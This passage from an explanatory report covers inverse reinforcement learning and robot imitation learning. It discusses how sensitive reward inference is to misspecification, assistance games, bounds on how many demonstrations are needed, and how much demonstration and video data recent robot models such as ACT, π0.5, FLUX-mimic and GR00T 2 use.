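### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of human choice will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues first show that it can lead to a large one. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the probabilities of exactly the recorded actions, and real people are unlikely to have biases that match a dataset so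 closely.

Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues proved that

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D.

D, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the person's action probabilities differ from the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving D halves the limit on the error. The constant c comes from the condition, called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that if raising a reward weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further won't make the action attractive again. The team also found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, even though it sounds natural.

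They then varied the error in simulations. In three grid worlds, the learner inferred one number, the reward for reaching a goal. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time, and some demonstrators underestimated this risk while others cared too little about later rewards. In versions of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner inferred the landing pad's position from demonstrators that misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished training. The error in the inferred number grew less than proportionally with the difference in behaviour, with no sudden jumps.

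Ten people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to copy them, then changed the learner's model of the player in stages from near-optimal play to this policy. The inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

Skalse and Abate's 2022 results are much less reassuring. They proved that a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality will find the right optimal policies as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. But it is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if its one mistake is the value of β. A learner that assumes an optimal expert has no such guarantee, whatever its mistake. None of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities.

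That left open whether a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 they rank all policies the same way, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at about 0.5 they are almost unrelated. If either the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

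Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the van's driver uses a discount factor of 0.98 per step, but the learner assumes 0.99. The learner can give the school street a potential of 1,000, which adds 990 to the reward for entering it and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving. At a discount factor of 0.99, the two changes cancel, so the new reward fits the driver's behaviour exactly as well as the original. At 0.98, the later −1,000 counts as only −980, which leaves a bonus of 10 for driving past the school, more than the original penalty of 5. A closer guess at the discount factor wouldn't help, because the learner could choose a larger potential.

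Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between weights. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close by that measure, but rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best. However, Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst case among all possible reward functions, and they suggest that limiting the candidates might avoid some of it. Hong and colleagues limited them in their experiments, since a learner with one unknown number cannot represent a potential of 1,000 on the school street. A short list of well-chosen features may therefore protect against small errors in the model of the person, provided that the list includes what the person cares about.

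### When the best lesson isn't the best performance

A person who knows that a robot is watching has a reason to behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now often called an *assistance game*. The person and the robot act in the same environment and see each other's actions. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows its weights, θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning, but both can increase the total reward that the person and the robot share.

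In a small example, p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects an expert performance learns from this only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. This demonstration is worth 0.02 less than the expert one but raises the value of the robot's output by 4.1.

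If both sides take this into account, the person makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, two staples and 90 more are worth 92 × 51/92 = 51, the same as 51 of each.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and instructive demonstrations on a simulated grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In expert demonstrations, the demonstrator went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. In instructive ones, the demonstrator gave up some reward to visit other good areas. The robot used maximum entropy IRL, which doesn't account for teaching, but it still learned better from the instructive demonstrations and earned more reward afterwards. It did best when it assumed the demonstrator was moderately rational. It learned nothing if it assumed random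 behaviour, and if it assumed perfect behaviour, too many reward functions predicted the same path for it to tell them apart.

The "people" in this experiment were programs that knew how the robot would learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real person and a robot can't agree on their policies in advance. A robot that expects to be taught can also misinterpret actions that weren't meant to teach. In the staples example, a person with θ = 0.49 who wasn't thinking about the robot would make two staples. A robot that expected teaching would conclude that θ was below 0.45, which rules out the true value.

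Finding the best pair of policies is also difficult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a planning problem for a single agent that can't see part of the state, but such problems are hard too. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues cut the computation exponentially in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and allowed for people who aren't fully rational. In their larger examples, the best solutions again had the person teaching and the robot interpreting the person's actions as lessons. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes even this faster approach as too slow for a robot to use while it works, and offers an exact solution for tasks in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty.

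*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who each use their own algorithm to learn over many rounds. In the long run, the algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computing problem, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists think is false.

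## How many demonstrations it takes to estimate a reward

Sample complexity is the number of demonstrations a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. For the toll-road driver it follows from a standard formula. If the driver pays the toll on a share q of n trips, the standard error of the estimated log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), is about

1 / √(n q (1 − q)).

When q is 80 per cent, the standard error is 0.25 for 100 trips and 0.025 for 10,000, as before, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data. The strength of a preference is harder to measure in a very consistent driver. If the driver paid on 99 per cent of trips, 100 trips would give a standard error of about 1, and reducing that to 0.25 would take about 1,600 trips.

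Suppose the program also has trips on the second road, where the toll saves five minutes and the driver pays it on half the trips. With 100 trips on each road, its estimate that a toll is as bad as five minutes of travel has a standard error of about 0.7 minutes. With 10,000 on each, the error is about four seconds. Few decisions need that much precision. A toll road that saves ten minutes is still worth taking if the estimate is slightly off, and wrongly avoiding one that saves five and a half leaves the driver worse off by the equivalent of only half a minute. Small errors in a reward change only close decisions, so the loss they cause usually shrinks faster than the errors do.

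### A guarantee that takes 640 hours of driving

Abbeel and Ng proved that their feature-matching method comes within ε of the expert's total reward, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

Here k is the number of features, and ε(1 − γ) is the permitted loss as a share of the largest possible total. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, because the program estimates only k averages. The test grid had 16,384 squares and 64 features, and a grid with a million squares and the same features would have the same bound. The table gives some values for δ = 5 per cent.

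| Task | Features | Permitted loss | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, rewarded blocks known | about 6 | 10% | 6,600 |
| Driving simulator | 15 | 10% | 19,000 |
| Grid, all blocks | 64 | 10% | 100,000 |
| Driving simulator | 15 | 1% | 1.9 million |

At two minutes each, 19,000 drives would take 640 hours, but Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute drive for each style. They judged the results by eye, which is a much weaker standard than the one the bound guarantees. But in the grid experiment they could measure the reward, and a few demonstrations were enough there too.

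The numbers are large because the proof allows for worst cases. It starts with Hoeffding's inequality, by which, if each feature's total is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the chance that its average over m demonstrations is wrong by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2τ²m). This bound has to hold even for a driver whose trips all fall at one end of the range or the other, though most drivers are far more regular. The proof then allows for all k averages being wrong by the maximum amount at once. The final guarantee also covers every possible set of weights, including one that puts the entire reward on the feature the program has estimated least accurately.

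*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) compares a tighter bound of this type with a Bayesian alternative. The Bayesian method draws many rewards from the posterior, calculates how much a policy would lose under each, and sets a limit above about 95 per cent of those losses. Brown and Niekum tested both on 200 random grids, each with 81 squares and eight features. After nine demonstrations, the older bound was 47.5, although no policy on these grids can lose more than 10. The Bayesian limit was 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it held in 98 per cent of the grids. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

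A worst-case calculation can even favour the wrong policy. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave the program one safe 100-step drive and three ready-made policies to rank. A calculation based on the worst possible weights ranked a policy that tried to hit other cars above one that avoided them but preferred the right-hand lane. The dangerous policy's lane use was closer to the demonstration, and the car spent far more time in lanes than in collisions. The Bayesian method ranked all three policies correctly.

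The Bayesian method needs less data because it assumes more about the expert. When a fifth of the demonstrator's steps were random but the method assumed near-perfect skill, its upper limit on the loss was often below the true loss. With a suitable model of the expert, a robot can use this limit to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) tested this in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a grid with 25 squares and four features. The limit fell almost to zero within five or six demonstrations, each a single correct action.

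### Waiting for rare situations

A learner without features to generalise from has to see every state that matters. Lazzati and Metelli's program, which plans with the average of the rewards that fit, can calculate that average exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

N ≥ ln(|S|/δ) / p

demonstrations, if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. |S| is the number of states the expert visits, and p is the chance that a demonstration includes the rarest of them. The reasoning is the same as for the behaviour cloning bound that doesn't depend on the horizon, with unseen states in place of bad policies. The chance that N demonstrations miss any of the states is at most |S|e⁻ᵖᴺ, which falls to δ at the value of N above.

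With 1,000 states, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the program needs about 9,900 demonstrations. A million states would raise this only to about 16,800. But if the rarest state appeared in one demonstration in 100, about 990 would be enough. Most of the 9,900 demonstrations add nothing new. They are needed to capture the rarest state, but a state that appears in half of them is recorded nearly 5,000 times.

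*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier theory on the sample complexity of IRL assumed a perfectly rational expert. With such an expert, one visit to each state is enough to determine the best policy. A Boltzmann-rational expert sometimes takes a worse action, so the learner has to see the same choice repeatedly. If the toll-road choice came up in only one demonstration in 1,000, the learner would need about 100,000 demonstrations to see it 100 times. Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee for Boltzmann-rational experts includes a factor of 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the reward. With four actions, each taken at least 5 per cent of the time, and ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires about five billion demonstrations for the same 1,000 states. Like the 19,000 drives, this number is certain to be enough, but a real learner might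 need far fewer.

Rare states are less of a problem when they share features with common ones. A program can learn a driver's dislike of hard braking in ordinary traffic and apply it on a road that no recording covers. It can't do this for something that happens only rarely, such as a child running into the road. Abbeel and Ng's bound doesn't ensure that a car handles such events well, because it concerns average performance. An event on one trip in 1,000 can change a feature's average by at most 0.1 per cent of its maximum, so a car that handled the event wrongly every time could still satisfy the 10 per cent guarantee. Reducing the permitted loss to 0.1 per cent raises the bound for 15 features to about 190 million drives.

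Staging a rare situation may take fewer demonstrations than waiting for it to occur. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a program chooses, for each demonstration, the environment that should reveal the most about the weights that are still uncertain. In a simulation with 100 small mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen this way worked as well as 100 collected by going through the mazes in turn. The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach had the same reward.

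### Faster rates, if the features are known

Many IRL methods, including maximum causal entropy IRL and GAIL, are based on a *min-max* problem. They find the reward under which the recorded behaviour falls least short of the best possible behaviour, when behaviour is scored by its reward plus a bonus for randomness. Maximum likelihood methods find the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the two approaches are equivalent with unlimited data, but with limited data they are equivalent only if the outcome of every action is certain.

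When outcomes are random, the recordings include some luck. Suppose a driver happens to get green lights all week. The min-max method fits the reward to the short travel times, so it may overestimate how much the driver cares about time. Maximum likelihood scores only the driver's choices, but its search can get stuck at a poor solution when outcomes are random, which can't happen with the min-max method.

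Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure accuracy by D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's. They proved that D falls as 1/n for the min-max method, whereas earlier guarantees for IRL gave 1/√n. Reducing the guaranteed error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations rather than a hundred times as many. In the toll-road example, D averages about 1/(2n), or 0.005 after 100 trips. This is consistent with the large number of demonstrations needed to estimate the log-odds precisely, because D depends on the square of the error in them.

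When outcomes are certain and the number of demonstrations, n, is large, D averages about d/(2n), where d is the number of weights to learn. For 15 weights, 375 drives would reduce D to 0.02, which is small enough to keep the average loss within 10 per cent of the largest possible total. That is about a fiftieth of the 19,000 drives in the table. But the figure of 375 holds on average, not with 95 per cent probability, and only if the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a reward of the assumed form.

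Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that no method can improve on this rate when outcomes are certain. Even if the learner already knows the weights to within a small region, there is some expert in that region for which the learner's squared error will be at least a constant times d/n with probability at least one half. When outcomes are random, nobody knows whether a practical algorithm can reach the best possible rate.

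These results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner knows in advance. They do not cover the largest Google Maps model, which has 360 million parameters. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead estimates the expert's policy first and then reconstructs a reward from it, so its error depends on how complex a set of policies the learner considers.

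### What practice can replace

Abbeel and Ng, like Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, count only demonstrations in their guarantees, because they assume the program can already work out the best behaviour for any reward. Adversarial methods such as GAIL have to learn from practice how the environment responds. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out how many demonstrations and how much practice such a method needs.

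In each round, their algorithm acts in the environment and chooses a reward that favours the expert's recordings over its own attempts. It also fits a model of the environment to those attempts and plans a new policy. If every run's total reward lies between 0 and 1, then, leaving out constants and smaller terms, it comes within ε of the expert with

- σ_E² ln|R| / ε² demonstrations, and
- σ² d_E ln|P| / ε² practice runs.

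|R| is the number of candidate rewards and |P| the number of candidate models of the environment. σ_E² and σ² are the largest variances in total reward for the expert and for the policies the program might try, and d_E measures how hard the environment is to explore. A larger set of possible environments requires more practice but no more demonstrations.

Practice can't fully replace demonstrations. Li and colleagues constructed tasks on which any method needs at least a constant times σ_E²/ε² demonstrations, however much the program practises. The program can do without demonstrations only when there is a single candidate reward, which makes the problem ordinary reinforcement learning.

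They also tested the algorithm on simulated robots, with 64 demonstrations for each. On a humanoid robot, behaviour cloning earned 6 per cent of the expert's reward, GAIL 27 per cent and the new algorithm 99 per cent. The differences were smaller on two simpler robots. Cloning earned 79 per cent on Hopper and 58 per cent on Walker2d, while the new algorithm earned 96 and 90 per cent. GAIL also practises, so its poor result on the humanoid shows that how a program uses practice matters too.

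### When a reward takes fewer demonstrations than a policy

Li and colleagues compare their results with the bounds for behaviour cloning. In the table, L_R is the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, and L_Π is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The table again omits constants.

| Expert's choices | Outcomes of actions | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
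| Fixed | Certain | L_Π / ε | L_R / ε |
| Fixed | Random | L_Π / ε | σ² L_R / ε² |
| Random | Certain or random | σ² L_Π / ε² | σ² L_R / ε² |

The method with fewer candidates to choose from usually needs fewer demonstrations. The exception is when the expert's choices are fixed but the environment is unpredictable. For example, if a driver always takes the ring road through heavy and variable traffic, a cloning program only has to copy the turns. An adversarial program matches how much time the driver spends on each stretch, so it needs many trips to average out the variation in traffic.

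The set of possible rewards can be much smaller than the set of possible policies. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, which has 16,384 squares and four possible actions in each, L_Π is about 22,700, while L_R is only about 147 if each of the 64 reward weights can take ten values. Moves on this grid sometimes fail at random, which favours cloning, but according to the table, estimating the reward still takes fewer demonstrations than cloning unless the permitted loss is below about 0.2 per cent.

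Cloning can also be limited to a smaller set of policies. Abbeel and Ng tried policies that treated all 256 squares in a block alike. These did better at first than copying the expert square by square, but they never reached the expert's performance, because no policy that simple could match the expert's behavior.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reach a similar conclusion for feature-based models. When outcomes are certain, the number of demonstrations needed to learn either a reward or a policy is proportional to its number of weights, d. IRL is therefore better when a few features describe what the expert wants but the resulting behaviour is complicated. Cloning is better when the behaviour is simple and none of the candidate rewards would produce it, as with a driver who turns left at the church out of habit.

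When a learner must act in new environments, the variety of its demonstrations can matter more than the choice of method. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave each method 100 demonstrations and then tested it in 1,000 unfamiliar environments. The rewards had a separate weight for every state and action, so they were no simpler than a policy. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, the worst-case loss was about a fifth larger with a learned reward than with a cloned policy. When the program could choose demonstrations from ten environments, the loss with a learned reward fell by about half in one test and by about five-sixths in another.

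## How much demonstration data robots use, and what reduces it

The number of demonstrations required for the theoretical guarantees ranges from a few hundred to several billion. Engineers usually record robot demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer stores the camera images and joint positions. Some robots now learn a new task from five such recordings, but only after training on hundreds of thousands of hours of other data.

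### What an hour of robot data takes

Collecting demonstrations can be quick and inexpensive. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) used an SO-101, a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. An operator moved a second arm by hand, the robot arm copied its movements, and a computer recorded images from two cameras and the positions of all the joints 30 times a second. The task was to put a green felt ball in a basket and leave two red ones alone. A demonstration lasted 17 seconds on average, so all 225 took just over an hour in total. Testing the trained policies took much longer, with 1,340 attempts of up to 30 seconds each over 17 days.

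Demonstrations are harder to collect in factories. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by BMW and the start-up mimic robotics that recorded 219 hours of teleoperation on 20 car-production tasks, such as clipping a cable into place. The robot, the parts and the fixtures all had to be available while the operators worked. According to *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), this makes data collection a significant part of the cost of introducing a new operation.

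Teleoperated recordings contain only movements the robot can make, because the robot made them. But the operator often can't feel the object in the robot's grip, which makes delicate work clumsy. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) considers expense the biggest drawback, since every hour of data occupies a robot and a person. As he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. A 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, a conference series, puts the limit at 24 hours of data per robot per day, which no real robot or operator could keep up.

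Developers of language models didn't have this problem at the start. Potter cites an estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist, and people wrote most of it for their own purposes. People had no similar reason to record the joint angles of robots doing housework.

### From a million recordings to a million hours

In 2022, Google researchers published RT-1, an early attempt to train one policy for many robot tasks. A year later, laboratories pooled a million recordings in Open X-Embodiment. If these averaged 20 seconds, as the BMW project's teleoperated recordings did, they would total around 5,600 hours.

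The largest new collections are mainly video from cameras that people wore on their heads or bodies while they worked. Reka, an AI company, released 10,865 hours of household video. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports a 50,000-hour collection with labeled hand movements. In November 2026, NVIDIA opened 100,000 hours of Human-1M. O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026) describes the full collection as a million hours of video combined with head and hand tracking.

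NVIDIA introduced a robot model called GR00T 2 in the same month. Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026) lists the model's training data by type, with 17 times as much human video as teleoperation.

| Collection | Type of recording | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Robots in many laboratories | Over 1 million recordings |
| BMW and mimic | Teleoperated robots | 219 hours (40,098 recordings) |
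| BMW and mimic | People wearing cameras | 77 hours (15,119 recordings) |
| RekaDaily-10k | People at home | 10,865 hours |
| Open-HumanWAM-50K | People, with hand movements | 50,000 hours |
| GR00T 2 training data | Teleoperated robots | 23,500 hours |
| GR00T 2 training data | People using handheld grippers | 10,184 hours |
| GR00T 2 training data | People wearing cameras | 402,730 hours |
| Human-1M | People, with head and hand tracking | 1 million hours, 100,000 of them open |

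O'Shei thinks a fleet of teleoperated robots would take decades to record as many hours as the open part of Human-1M. That seems too pessimistic, since 100 robots working eight hours a day would need about four months. A large company could also afford the wages. At $30 an hour per operator, GR00T 2's 23,500 hours would cost about $700,000 and a million hours would cost $30 million, before paying for the robots, the workspace and the recordings that have to be thrown away. Human video avoids the cost of the robots, and people can record it during work they would be doing anyway.

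### One ball, 12 to 200 demonstrations

Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations of the green-ball task. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones.

ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) learned the task from scratch, apart from an image encoder already trained on ordinary photographs. So did Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by refining random noise. The other two were vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, with 4.1 billion parameters, had already trained on a large collection of recordings from many robots. SmolVLA, a smaller model, had trained on recordings shared by users of low-cost robots.

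| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

ACT succeeded in one of 40 attempts when trained on 12 demonstrations, and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100. The extra 88 demonstrations took about 25 minutes to record. π0.5 did far better than ACT when data was scarce, but stopped improving after 25 demonstrations. ACT's lead at 100 and 200 demonstrations could be due to chance, because each success rate comes from 40 attempts and has a margin of error of about 15 points. Other studies on low-cost arms have generally found that pretrained models do better than ACT.

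Earlier training on other robots doesn't guarantee good results from a few demonstrations. SmolVLA had such training, but it did hardly better than ACT with 12 demonstrations and apparently worse with 25, partly because the arm never moved in nearly half of its attempts.

The recordings also show how ACT improved with more demonstrations. With 12 demonstrations, the arm always started moving, but in 47 of 60 attempts it closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 attempts and delivered nearly every ball it picked up. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball almost every time, and most of its remaining failures were in grasping.

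ACT's failure rate fell from 55 per cent to 7.5 per cent when the number of demonstrations doubled from 50 to 100. It fell much faster than the bound of Foster, Block and Misra, which only halves when the data doubles. An engineer therefore can't safely extrapolate from a few early results. After 50 demonstrations, ACT might have seemed to need several hundred.

The levelling-off at 100 and 200 demonstrations is hard to interpret. Policies of the same kind trained for the same number of steps regardless of dataset size, so training used each image about 17 times less often with 200 demonstrations than with 12. Some policies may have needed longer training. The room was also only about half as bright during testing as during recording.

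Some changes that required no new demonstrations made a larger difference than more data. Each recording began with a few seconds before the operator moved, and Diffusion Policy apparently learned to stay still. It failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut these pauses, 17 per cent of all images, it failed to start in only 15 of 150, and its success rate rose from 3 to 33 per cent. For π0.5, the choice of which parameters to retrain mattered even more. Adjusting fewer than one in a thousand parameters led to success in 4 of 110 attempts, while retraining the whole part of the model that produces movements led to success in 130 of 200.

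All of this concerns one task on one table. A robot that has to work in other rooms needs a different kind of data. Cowling summarises a 2025 study by Lin and others, which found that success in new settings rises roughly as a power law with the number of rooms and objects in the training data, meaning that each doubling improves the result by about the same proportion. This variety mattered more than the number of demonstrations per room or object, and Chisari and colleagues note that the benefit of recording more of those soon diminished. The finding is consistent with the shortcuts that Xing, Luo and colleagues found in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment.

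### Learning from people's hands

A video of somebody packing parts shows how the parts move and bend but contains no commands for a robot. A *video-action model* can still use the video to learn how a scene will change. It needs robot recordings only to learn which movements would bring that change about.

The BMW project's model, FLUX-mimic, is built on the video generator FLUX 3. At each step, the generator receives the camera images and a written instruction and makes a first rough computation of what will happen next, without producing a finished video. A smaller network takes the generator's internal results and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a chunk of movements.

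Chisari and colleagues tested how much teleoperation the model needed to pick soft foam covers from a bin and arrange them in a row. They trained versions of it on one to 32 hours of demonstrations and made 40 attempts with each. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that the model completed the final stage in 45 per cent of attempts after one hour, 77.5 per cent after two and 95 per cent after eight, with no clear improvement beyond that. It did better with a quarter of the demonstrations than either of two rival policies did with all of them.

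Two hours is still a lot of data, about 370 demonstrations at the project's average length. The video generator had also trained on millions of hours of video, including the project's entire collection and therefore this task. The result doesn't show how much teleoperation the model would need for a task that wasn't in the training video.

Video prediction seemed to help. A version trained to predict both video and movements packed the covers in 20 of 20 attempts, while one trained to predict only movements did so in 13 of 20. Both started from the same video generator, so the difference came from the later training. The comparison with π0.5 is harder to interpret. On robots with human-like hands, FLUX-mimic completed 83 per cent of attempts across four tasks and π0.5 completed 28 per cent. On robots with simple grippers, they tied at 60 per cent on two tasks. π0.5 had not trained on industrial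 tasks before this project, so video may explain only part of FLUX-mimic's advantage.

GR00T 2 also predicts video and movements together. NVIDIA tested it on 50 tasks that nobody had demonstrated on the test robot. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, according to Le Fil Robotique. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports 71 per cent with one demonstration per task and 95 per cent with five. Five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of robot data, and the extra training took half an hour on one consumer graphics card.

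People can demonstrate some tasks without using the robot. A robot hand lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted it in 65 per cent of attempts after people had demonstrated the task without a robot. A different robot assembled a toy truck in 60 per cent of attempts after people had demonstrated the task with a handheld gripper. In *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 易 (2026) points out that the model still needs some general movement data from the robot itself to learn how the robot's body works.

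More human video improved these results, though slowly. GR00T 2's average progress on 72 tasks with real robots rose from 50 to 70 per cent as NVIDIA added video, according to 易. For an earlier model, GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA reports that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled the average share of a task that the robot completed. If every doubling of the video raised that share by the same proportion, the increase was a little over 17 per cent each time. An extra thousand hours would therefore improve results much more when added to a small collection than to a large one.

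Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 model can learn from a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds without further training. It keeps the demonstration in its short-term input, much as a chatbot keeps an example in a conversation. On ten short tasks, such as unscrewing a jar, it succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts. Five minutes of data and a brief round of training raised this to 83 per cent.

### Five demonstrations and 436,000 hours

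The number of demonstrations per task and the amount of data used to train a model can differ greatly. The success rates in the next table can't be compared directly because the tasks differ in difficulty.

| System | New demonstrations for the task | Success | Earlier training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 (28 minutes) | 93% | Photographs, for the image encoder |
| π0.5 | 25 (7 minutes) | 70% | Recordings from many robots |
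| FLUX-mimic | 2 hours | 77.5% | Millions of hours of video, including this task |
| GR00T 2 | 5 (under 3 minutes) | 95% | 436,000 hours of people and robots, plus the data behind the video model it is built on |

The earlier data was worth collecting only if enough tasks share it. GR00T 2 needs about 25 minutes less recording for a new task than ACT needed for the green ball. If every new task saved that much, it would take about 56,000 tasks to save the 23,500 hours spent recording teleoperation for GR00T 2, not counting the human video. If each new task saved 24 hours on a factory robot, fewer than 1,000 tasks would be enough.

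Few companies have that many tasks, but they don't have to collect the data themselves. NVIDIA planned to release GR00T 2's weights in December 2026, so many users could benefit from one large collection. Someone with a single simple task and half an hour to record demonstrations may not need the model. Besides saving recording time, the earlier training can let a robot attempt tasks nobody has demonstrated, which is useful to someone who can't predict what the robot will be asked to do.

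### Working out the actions from the video

Another way to use video is to reconstruct the missing actions. An *inverse dynamics model* takes two consecutive states and predicts which action led from the first to the second. If the delivery van is at the depot in one image and on the ring road in the next, the driver must have turned onto the ring road.

OpenAI's VPT, published in 2022, used this method for the video game Minecraft. Contractors played while a program recorded the screen and their actions. OpenAI trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings, used it to label gameplay videos from the internet, and then trained a policy on the labelled videos by behaviour cloning. Researchers have since applied variants of the method to self-driving cars and to programs that operate computers.

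Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, compare this with a second method, which trains a video model v to predict the next state. To act, the program predicts a next state and asks the inverse dynamics model h which action would lead there. The probability of an action is then

π(a | s) = Σ h(a | s, s′) v(s′ | s),

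where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. With unlimited video and flexible enough models, the two methods produce the same policy. With unlimited labelled recordings as well, that policy is the expert's own.

The advantage over cloning comes when labelled recordings are scarce. Morin and colleagues argue that an inverse dynamics model usually needs less data than a policy, even though it has twice as many inputs, for two reasons. The rule it has to learn is often simpler, because it depends on how the world works rather than on the expert's plans. The rule is also often less random, since the next state usually reveals the action even when the expert's choice was unpredictable.

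The toll-road driver illustrates the second reason. A cloning program needs about 100 trips labelled with the driver's actions to estimate the log-odds of paying the toll with a standard error of 0.25. An inverse dynamics model needs perhaps one labelled trip on each road to learn which turn leads where. The program can then count the turns in 10,000 unlabelled videos and reduce the standard error to 0.025. Morin and colleagues proved more generally that if the video model is perfect, the policy's average error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never larger than the inverse dynamics model's.

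The method can't recover an action that leaves no trace in the video, and two grips of different strength may look the same. The theory also assumes that the same expert, acting through the same body, produced both the labelled and the unlabelled recordings. That is roughly true of people playing Minecraft. But a person's hand and a robot's gripper move differently, so a model that has learned which commands move the gripper can't simply label a video of the hand. The hand tracking in Human-1M helps because engineers can translate a hand's path into a path for a robot. As O'Shei notes, the video still lacks information about forces, touch and the limits of the robot's motors.

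A third method generates its own labels. In an algorithm called LAPO, one network takes two consecutive states and produces a short code. A second network has to reconstruct the second state from the first state and the code, so the code must contain whatever the action changed. LAPO trains a policy to predict these codes, then uses a small labelled set to translate the policy's output into real actions. Morin and colleagues instead translate the codes first, label all the video with the resulting actions and then train a policy to imitate it. This worked better on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. It uses the labelled data for an easier task, since the code comes from two states and the policy's output comes from only one.

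### Practising after the lesson

A cloned policy can't learn much from its own failures by imitation, because copying a failed attempt would train it to fail again. Reinforcement learning can use failures as well as successes. *Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Q-Planning, which leaves the cloned policy unchanged and trains a second network to evaluate the actions it proposes.

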